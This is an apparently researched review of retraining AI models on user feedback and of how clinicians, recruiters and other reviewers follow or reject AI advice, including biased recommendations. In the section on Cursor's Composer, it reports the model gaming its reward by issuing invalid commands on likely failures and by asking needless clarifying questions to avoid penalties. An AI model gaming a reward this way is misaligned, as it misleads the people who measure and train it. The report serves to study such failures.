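A typed complaint contains more information than a click. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again and gave some feedback in 26.5% of their messages, but expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%. *WildReward* (2026) classified 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection more strictly and found that 82% contained no clear feedback and 17% were negative. Some complaints were unjustified, such as those about correct refusals.

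Jin and colleagues did improve a model with this material. They had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rewrite its unsatisfactory responses using the user's feedback, discarded rewrites that scored worse than the original, and trained the model to prefer the rest. The model got better at following instructions and suiting individual users. A version of the method also raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. In that experiment, however, the feedback came from simulated users, which used human annotators' labels to point out the faulty step in a maths solution. The reasoning result therefore shows that a model can learn from accurate criticism, but it doesn't show that ordinary users provide such criticism.

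Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that using the content of users' feedback improved performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) think such studies underrate feedback because they use language models as judges. The researchers planted errors in good answers and asked two models to revise the answers, with and without feedback.

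| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |

A strong language model then judged which revision was better in the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. For the large model's revisions in real conversations, the judge chose the right one only 34% of the time. An operator who relies on such a judge to compare an old model with a new one could therefore reject a real improvement. The evidence is solid for planted errors but weak for real conversations, where the automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with human annotators. The models in the experiment also only revised single answers and were not retrained.

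*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports the closest experiment to periodic fine-tuning. A small model attempted 30 tasks a day, such as finding a product in a simulated shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp did 127 runs with different judges, each lasting from two weeks to a year.

When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp also tried a separate model that read the user's reactions. One version looked reliable beforehand, mistaking only 2.9% of negative reactions for positive ones. But it took polite remarks from users who had given up as signs of success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training on those remarks. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training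 on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of self-judging, apparently because this version accepted too few examples.

In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had said thank you. Interpreting feedback better can't help when the user doesn't know the answer, which is often the case when people ask a chatbot for a citation.

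Across 97 two-week runs, models tended to end up worse when a larger share of the accepted attempts were failures (correlation −0.81). This is direct evidence for the theoretical loop described earlier, in which missed errors become training examples. However, the models were tiny, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the users were simulated.

### Retraining every few hours

Some companies already retrain on live use much more often than nightly. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, describes its process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues), an undated company post about Composer 1.5, a model it released in February 2026. The company turns users' responses to the model's work into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version, all in about five hours.

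Cursor reports that users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the figures. If they are accurate, the gains are modest but useful.

The model also learned two ways to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated rewards.

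Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use, because real users want their work done and will object. This is true only of failures that users notice. Cursor discovered the excess of questions through its own monitoring, and code with a hidden bug can stay in a project for months while counting as a success.

### Clinical models that drift

Hospitals have been updating models with new data for longer. Their risk models usually output a probability, such as a patient's chance of kidney injury. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk go on to have the injury. Davis and colleagues built several models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on later years (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). The models continued to rank patients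 well by risk, but they increasingly overestimated it.

One remedy is to refit the model, which means estimating all its weights again from recent data. A cheaper one is recalibration, which keeps the model and adjusts only its final output:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b log(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the old probability and p′ the new one. If better care halves every patient's odds of injury, setting a to −0.69 and b to 1 fixes the model, and a predicted risk of 20% becomes 11%. With a positive b, recalibration can't change which of two patients the model ranks higher. If a new drug has made one risk factor harmless, the operator needs to refit.

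Refitting isn't always better than a simpler correction, because it estimates many more numbers and can fit chance patterns in a small sample as if they were real changes. Davis and colleagues (2019), in *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, devised a test that selects the simplest adequate update. In simulations, it generally selected a simple correction when only the overall rate of injury had changed, and refitting when the links between risk factors and injury had changed. The selected updates gave calibration at least as good as more complex ones did. But on real hospital data, small samples sometimes led the test to select a simpler update than later results supported.

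Both remedies can fail if doctors act on the model's predictions. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of the injury without treatment, treatment halves that risk, and the model flags everyone above 30%. Doctors treat the flagged group, and only 20% have the injury. In the new data, the model seems to have predicted twice the true risk. If an operator refits or recalibrates it on that data, it will predict 20% and no longer flag these patients. They will then go untreated, 40% of them will have the injury, and the next update will make the model flag them again.

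A model's predictions can also influence the labels used to retrain it. If a doctor records a diagnosis because the software suggested it, a false alarm enters the next training set as a confirmed case. Adam and colleagues (2020) warn in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* that feedback loops between a model and its future data can make the model worse. More data from the same hospital won't fix either problem. The operator would need to record who was treated because of the model and account for it, or get some diagnoses from doctors who hadn't seen the prediction.

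### Falling error rates in newer models

Checking whether a newer model fabricates less than an older one seems like the simplest test of retraining. In Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA comparison, wrong answers fell from 77% with o4-mini to 21% with the later GPT-5-mini, mostly because GPT-5-mini declined more questions. It was also more accurate on the questions it answered. If o4-mini had declined questions at random until it answered as few as GPT-5-mini, it would have got about 8% right and 29% wrong, whereas GPT-5-mini got twice as many right and fewer wrong.

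Fine-tuning may well explain much of this, but the comparison can't show it. Besides fine-tuning, two released models can differ in size, pre-training data and how much they reason before answering. The SimpleQA questions are also public, so a later model's training data may include some of them. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, a developer would have to take one model and change only its fine-tuning, as Wei and colleagues did with Llama.

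## Experiments on reviewers given wrong or fabricated outputs

Researchers usually measure how often people reject wrong AI outputs by showing them outputs that the researchers know are wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) used this method with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Three physicians then scored everyone's reasoning without knowing who had seen the errors.

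Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors in the error-free group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the raw gap of 11.6 points means an average loss of about 23 points in those cases. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and only about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

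### The group without AI

Every doctor in the trial could consult ChatGPT, so there was no group working without AI to show how much harm the bad advice did. The flawed recommendations lowered the doctors' scores by less than 2 points if they would have scored 75% on their own, but caused the whole gap if they would have scored 85%.

The trial also lacked a group of untrained doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that it therefore shows that training did not prevent the effect, but not whether training reduced it. (A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning signal on 72 AI-trained physicians.)

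Researchers also disagree about whether to call the effect automation bias. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, gives its aim as measuring "the extent and patterns of automation bias". Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the term because wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A doctor who reads a false lab result in a colleague's letter will also tend to reach the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias.

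Some studies use an even looser standard. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts any response that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake unaided.

### Wrong advice from a machine or a colleague

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues tested whether the stated source of diagnostic advice matters. They gave chest X-rays and advice to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant judged eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice.

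Both groups made far worse diagnoses after receiving inaccurate advice, and the label made no significant difference. This is good support for the objection by Zwaan and colleagues, though it doesn't rule out a moderate effect of the label. The radiologists rated the advice as lower quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it about as much, so a survey of their attitudes would have been misleading about their behavior.

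The published figures imply that radiologists reached the right diagnosis in about half of the cases with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians in about 38%. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues describe 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians as "susceptible" because they got every such case wrong, but each person saw only two. If every radiologist had the same even chance of resisting bad advice, about a quarter would have got both cases wrong by chance. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 39%. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that some reviewers in either group are consistently more gullible than others. None of the personal traits that the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible.

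This experiment had no group without advice either. The researchers left it out because they considered judging someone else's answer a different task from producing one. This is reasonable for comparing two sources of advice. Rodman and Zwaan (2026), as summarised by HealthManagement.org in *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, want studies to test instead whether clinician and AI together do better than human reasoning alone. For that comparison, it matters little whether a special deference to machines causes the result.

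### How much experience protects a reviewer

For the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues grouped 27 radiologists by experience. They asked the radiologists to give each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category, as Sánchez reports it.

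| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. Experience made a difference only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced readers then chose the right category in only 45.5% of readings. Figures from the Radiological Society of North America show only five readers in that group, so this percentage comes from about 60 readings. The readers also did not assess the same images unaided.

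In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. Some markings were false alarms, such as one on a harmless variation in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the false marking was shown. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

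The same people read the same scans both ways, so the drop from 19 to 7 is much better evidence that false markings mislead novices than any comparison of right and wrong advice. The result for the most experienced readers is encouraging, but a modest effect could easily have gone undetected in 30 readings.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice reduced their accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline.

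### Failing to notice, to verify or to object

A reviewer who lets an error through may never have suspected the output, may have suspected it but not done the check that would settle the matter, or may have approved it despite good reason to think it wrong. Most experiments record only the final answer, which looks the same in all these cases, but a few recorded more.

When reviewers miss something the AI left out, the most likely explanation is that they didn't notice it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Their gaze patterns changed only when the prompts were incorrect. When the AI left a cancer unmarked, the readers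 had no false claim to doubt, and the missing mark seems to have steered them away from looking. This is a clear example of an error of omission, though the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

The same difficulty arises with text. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to recognise what is absent. It also gives one of the more favourable results for human review, in which checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That task is probably easy because a clinician who dictated a note knows roughly what it should contain, whereas a lawyer reading an AI's summary of an unfamiliar case has no memory of the case to check it against.

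People are less likely to check an AI's output when checking takes more effort. In one of the X-ray cases in *Do as AI say*, overlapping ribs looked like a nodule. The image viewer had contrast and magnification tools that should have led to the right diagnosis, but physicians did poorly on this case with either kind of advice. Liu, Han and colleagues cite earlier research in which people deferred to an AI more as its output became harder to corroborate. The second *International AI Safety Report* cites an annotation experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correcting took effort. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* is an extreme case, as he had the tools to look up his citations and never did.

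Checking can also take a lot of effort because the reviewer has to redo the work. A radiologist can test an AI's mark on an image by looking at the marked spot, but a doctor who receives a fluent argument for a diagnosis has to repeat much of the reasoning to find out whether it holds. Sánchez suggests this difference as a reason AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but presents it as a hypothesis that no trial has tested.

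There is only poor evidence that explanations reduce this problem by showing reviewers where to look. Liu, Han and colleagues find that adding visual or written reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. According to Sánchez, part of the reason is that many such explanations are approximations computed after the prediction and don't reproduce how the model reached it. A reviewer who reads one may therefore feel they have checked the output when they haven't.

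The X-ray experiment also gives some evidence that reviewers fail to object to advice they doubt. Radiologists rated inaccurate advice clearly lower than accurate advice, so as a group they could tell something was wrong with it. Yet they misdiagnosed about half of the cases, either by following the advice or by making another error. Physicians were also less confident in their diagnoses when they were wrong. Some apparently had doubts and didn't act on them, but the averages can't prove this because the radiologists who rated the bad advice low may have been the same ones who rejected it.

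In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they revised a mammogram reading after seeing the AI's. When they changed the category, they cited a finding they had overlooked about as often as they cited trusting the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. A reviewer who becomes more confident for that reason has learned nothing new about the image but is less likely to question the reading later.

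*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) had 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians diagnose patients using an AI system that gave some wrong advice, and examined their reasoning through think-aloud recordings and interviews. It traced many wrong decisions to lapses in how the physicians monitored their own reasoning while weighing the advice. That fits the distinction above, since physicians who lose track of what they concluded before seeing the advice can't compare the two.

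### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Reviewers might recover from early mistakes if they can see the results of their decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with two online experiments on a total of 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

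| | Drug works: "high" | Drug works: "low" | Drug useless: "high" | Drug useless: "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered if treated | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered if untreated | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug, 0 to 100 | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the experiment with the working drug, the physicians withheld it from 44% of the patients labelled "low", who would have benefited just as much as the others. At the recovery rates in the table, about 65% of the "high" patients and 48% of the "low" patients would get better. Comparing recoveries in the two groups would therefore seem to confirm the AI's labels, although the physicians' own choices had caused the difference. The predictions of the hospital models described earlier similarly affected the data by changing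 how patients were treated.

Physicians had some reason to keep relying on the label. The average physician in this experiment treated about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones, so few that the two groups' recovery rates could easily differ by 15 points by chance. A physician who initially believed the AI would have seen little evidence that clearly contradicted it.

The physicians' errors about the ineffective drug are harder to excuse. Treated and untreated patients recovered equally often, so the correct rating was zero, but the physicians gave ratings of 68 and 47, which are too far off to be due to chance. In both experiments, the rating for "high" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may therefore have judged how often patients recovered on the drug and ignored how often they recovered without it. That is a mistake in causal reasoning,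 and it would cause harm even without AI.

Deference to AI may have contributed little to this result. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, in a study that did not present the classification as coming from an AI. In the first physician experiment, attitudes to AI and trust in the system had no significant effect on how often people gave the drug. The physicians also had no patient histories or test results, and nobody told them whether anyone had validated the system. Still, the experiments show that reviewers may not discover that a system is uninformative even when they see the outcome of every decision.

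### Rejecting advice that is right

Reviewers can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) made all three of the comparisons that a full test of human review needs. They gave 50 physicians up to six complex cases, and half could use GPT-4 alongside the usual resources. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The interval around the adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians ran from −4 to +8 points, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not a large one.

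The trial didn't establish why the model's advantage disappeared. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Only the last two are failures of review. The result also comes from a 2024 study of one model, and later findings are somewhat more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks, and other studies that suggest larger gains when the model is combined with AI-literacy training or a collaborative workflow.

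Agarwal and colleagues examined underuse more closely by giving more than 225 radiologists an AI trained on roughly a quarter of a million X-rays. The AI reported probabilities and did not generate text. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, described the results in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. The AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, but access to it did not improve their accuracy on average. Their assessments moved towards the AI's, so they weren't ignoring it altogether. Confident predictions made them more accurate, especially predictions that a patient did not have the condition, but uncertain predictions made them less accurate than they were without the AI.

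The researchers compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence according to the rules of probability. If a radiologist and an AI had independent evidence, the correct calculation would be

final odds = starting odds × Lₚ × Lₐ,

where Lₚ and Lₐ say how many times likelier each one's evidence is if the patient has the disease than if not. The radiologists departed from the ideal in two ways. They gave the AI's assessment too little weight, which the researchers call AI neglect. They also acted as if its evidence were independent of theirs, when both had looked at the same X-ray.

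An invented case shows the effect of counting shared evidence twice. One patient in ten has pneumonia, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. The AI also reports 25%, but it used the same shadow, so its report adds no evidence and the right answer is still 25%. A radiologist who treats the report as fresh evidence triples the odds again and gets 50%. Telling this radiologist to trust the AI more would make the error worse, but if they trusted it less, they would lose its help in cases where it detects something they missed.

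Moehring and colleagues found that people also underused AI in a task closer to catching fabrications. Fact-checkers judged whether statements were true with the help of an AI's estimated probability. They sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true, and they did worse than the AI alone on cases where its confidence was very high. They underused the AI mainly because they thought their own information was much more accurate than it was, whereas the radiologists judged their own evidence well but undervalued the AI's.

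The same person can easily follow bad advice and reject good advice. Suppose a reviewer and a model disagree on 30 of 100 cases, with the model right in 20 and the reviewer right in 10. A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad, and accepts 60% of it either way, gains 12 right answers and loses 6, for a net gain of 6. Accepting everything would have given a net gain of 10, and accepting only the good advice a gain of 20. Researchers who looked only at the model's errors would find automation bias, while those who looked only at its correct answers would find algorithm aversion. Both result from the reviewer's poor ability to tell good advice from bad (a low d′), which a general instruction to be more sceptical or more trusting doesn't improve.

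### Planted errors and ordinary work

Researchers plant many errors because they need enough to count. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half of the flawed group's recommendations were wrong, as were a quarter of those in the chest X-ray experiment and 30% of Dratsch and colleagues' suggestions after the first ten. These error rates are probably much higher than those of most systems in use, and they affect whether a system seems to help. At the 30% error rate, Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced readers would choose the right category in 62% of cases. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and the readers responded to each kind of suggestion as they did in the experiment, they would be right in 77%. If they were right in 70% of cases without help, the suggestions would lower their accuracy at the 30% error rate and raise it at the 5% rate.

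These experiments may overstate how many errors reviewers catch in daily use, because seeing an error every few minutes may make people suspicious, whereas those who see one a month may stop looking. The experiments may also understate the catch rate. Participants in a simulation can't harm anyone, so they may take less care, and they usually can't order another test, question the patient or wait a day before deciding. A doctor with those options might catch an error that they would miss in a 75-minute exercise.

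The rate at which reviewers catch planted errors depends as much on how subtle researchers make those errors as on the reviewers themselves. A language model's own mistakes may also differ from those a researcher invents, particularly after preference training. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using errors the models had made.

Evidence from live use hints that clinicians sometimes rely less on AI text than the vignettes suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some physicians worked with a chatbot's assistance and others did not. A classifier trained to tell the two groups' clinical notes apart did little better than guessing, which the researchers consider compelling evidence that the physicians didn't copy the chatbot's content. The evidence is weaker than they claim, because the notes would also look alike if the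 chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway. The trial also did not test what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

AI-drafted replies to patients' messages show a similar pattern. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilots in working clinics, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited those they did use. But editing a draft doesn't necessarily mean correcting its errors. The drafts tended to be longer than the clinicians' own replies, and a doctor who edits one for length and tone may still miss a wrong dose.

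## Experiments on reviewers given biased recommendations

A physician can in principle discover a planted wrong diagnosis from the patient's file, but a reviewer can't tell from one candidate's file whether a recommendation is biased. Experiments on biased advice therefore measure how often reviewers choose people from each group, and whether that changes when they use a biased system, a less biased one or none. They rarely count how many biased recommendations reviewers catch.

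### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre experiment that the EDPS cites made all three comparisons. The experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. These "applicants" added up numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled in value, and decided how much of the 300 to pay back.

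The researchers used the results to train small random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, to predict who would do well. A "fair" AI used each applicant's age, education, income and interview score. A "generic" AI also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

Next, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. Each AI graded every applicant overall and on the characteristics it used. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had completed more sums or repaid more. The researchers told those with an AI how it treated gender and nationality.

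Participants who decided without AI favoured women. The published regression implies that they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time, although 51% of all participants had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, according to the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024).

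The 2025 publication is less consistent about this reversal. The reversal appears in its summary, as in the conference paper, but one results passage states only that both systems reduced discrimination against men. The reversal was clearest among male deciders. We can therefore be fairly confident that the generic AI moved choices towards men, but less confident that it moved them past equality.

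German deciders favoured German applicants without AI, and still did so when they used the fair AI, which ignored nationality. Italian deciders had no clear preference without AI, but they also discriminated against Italian applicants when they used the generic AI.

The study doesn't explain why the fair AI, which graded neither gender nor nationality, affected one bias and not the other. Chance may be part of the reason. The preference for women was only about four points to begin with, and the conference paper estimated each condition separately, so detecting a bias in one group of deciders but not in another doesn't necessarily mean the bias changed.

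### How weak reliance can shift group outcomes

The deciders followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they followed both weakly. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, although following both AIs equally readily sounds like automation bias.

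This cost the deciders money. Hiring professionals with the generic AI chose applicants who had completed 60 sums on average, while the applicants it recommended had completed 65. (The researchers had no separate applicants to test their models on, so the AI's advantage may be inflated.)

Weak reliance can still change group outcomes if the advice consistently leans one way. Suppose a recommendation raises an applicant's chance of being chosen by x percentage points, and the AI recommends the man in a share m of the pairs with one man and one woman. The share of women chosen then changes by

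−x(2m − 1).

If the AI recommends the man half the time, its effects cancel out. If x is 5 and the AI recommends the man in 90% of pairs, the share of women chosen falls from 54% to 50%. Nobody would notice this in a single decision, but over 10,000 decisions, 400 jobs would go to men instead of women. The AI's useful information has an equally small effect on decisions, which is why the deciders' results barely improved.

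Telling the professionals about the bias did not make them see the generic AI as unfair, and they rated both systems about equally fair. Their self-reported reliance on the AI did not predict how often they followed it. The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own views on fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

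The experiment has several limits. Adding up numbers is a poor stand-in for a job, and a table listed only six characteristics of each applicant. Employers also seldom know how a tool treats gender, let alone tell their recruiters. The fair AI was fair only in that the researchers had removed two inputs, which doesn't necessarily remove bias, as the career-break example showed.

### Résumé screening with racially biased advice

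In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found much stronger reliance. They analysed 1,526 hiring choices by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each choice, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five candidates to interview for one of 16 occupations. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men, all with similar qualifications. Their names and memberships of student and heritage groups signalled their race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded choices that included him, so one racial group always got two of the three places.

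Participants first chose candidates without AI. In later rounds they saw simulated recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often three real language models ranked white candidates higher, and also tested bias in the opposite direction. The table shows how often participants gave white candidates two of the three places.

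| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the advice was one-sided, participants' choices leaned the same way in 85% to 91% of cases. When the advice was moderately biased, they favoured white candidates about as often as the AI did. Choices made with balanced advice did not differ statistically significantly from those made without AI.

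The 90% figure reflects only which group got the majority of interview places, not how large that majority was. When reviewers received the most biased advice for high-status jobs, a white candidate had about a 95% chance of an interview and a candidate from the other group had about a 55% chance. Without AI, both had about a 75% chance.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain why Wilson and colleagues' participants relied on the AI so much more than those in Italy and Germany. The candidates were about equally qualified, so following the AI seemed to have no downside. The participants had little time and didn't know that the AI was biased. Accepting both candidates it recommended also determined which racial group made up the majority of those selected, because the remaining qualified candidates belonged to the other group. The result therefore applies best to close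 calls between qualified people. Real screening involves many of these, but also easier decisions in which a recruiter may rely less on the tool.

Having a low opinion of the AI did not fully protect participants from its bias. For high-status jobs, those who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates when it recommended only candidates from the other group. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

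Some participants in the experiment took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, while others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures suggesting high or low status, and employers use similar tests in unconscious-bias training. Taking it first shifted choices against racial stereotypes by about 13 points. For example, participants chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs.

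This only weakly supports such training. The overall interaction between test order and job status was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Wilson and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the test changed how people responded to the AI's advice. The test may have made people think about race and status without making them better at resisting a biased recommendation.

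### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers might follow an AI more readily when its advice matches what they already believe about a group. Researchers call this selective adherence, and it could make decisions unequal even when the AI treats groups equally. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women. If reviewers overturn 30% of the men's rejections and 10% of the women's, 35 men and 45 women remain wrongly rejected, a difference that the overall override rate of 20% would not show.

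Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They found no automation bias, meaning that participants did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which was conducted with civil servants.

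Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal. The civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, or the earlier result may have been due to chance.

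The Commission study gives little support for selective adherence either, although its conference paper concludes that deciders followed the generic AI more often when its bias matched their preferences. Deciders' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, as one would expect if the AI's influence added to their own bias. The 2025 publication is also inconsistent about whether the AI's bias toward Germans had more effect on German or Italian deciders.

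An experiment with risk scores provides some evidence that people use advice differently depending on a defendant's race. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked members of the public to predict defendants' risk with and without an algorithm's score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. Green and Chen report that the score led people to raise their risk predictions more for Black defendants and lower them more for white defendants.

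Anchoring and selective adherence need different remedies. A less biased score should produce less biased decisions if reviewers anchor on it, all moving towards it by the same amount. But even a perfectly fair score could widen the racial gap if reviewers adhere to it selectively, responding differently according to race.

The two accounts also differ on accuracy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the score did not make people's decisions more accurate, whereas Green and Chen emphasise that people with the score did worse than the score alone. People could improve with the score's help and still be less accurate than the score, so Green and Chen's point doesn't imply that the score failed to help.

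### Bias that remains or grows

Withdrawing a biased system may not restore a reviewer's earlier judgement. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute had people classify images of tissue samples in a simulated medical task. Some of them received AI recommendations with a systematic error. These people made the same kind of error, and kept making it when they later classified images without the AI.

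This is direct evidence that people can learn an AI's mistakes as if they were correct, but the images showed tissue samples, so the experiment didn't test racial or gender bias. People may learn an unfamiliar rule about tissue samples from an AI more easily than they change an old belief about women. The experiment was also too short to show whether the effect would last for months. If it did, recruiters who had learned a screening tool's bias would keep it after their employer removed the tool. Comparing their new decisions with the tool's old ones would then make the tool look sound.

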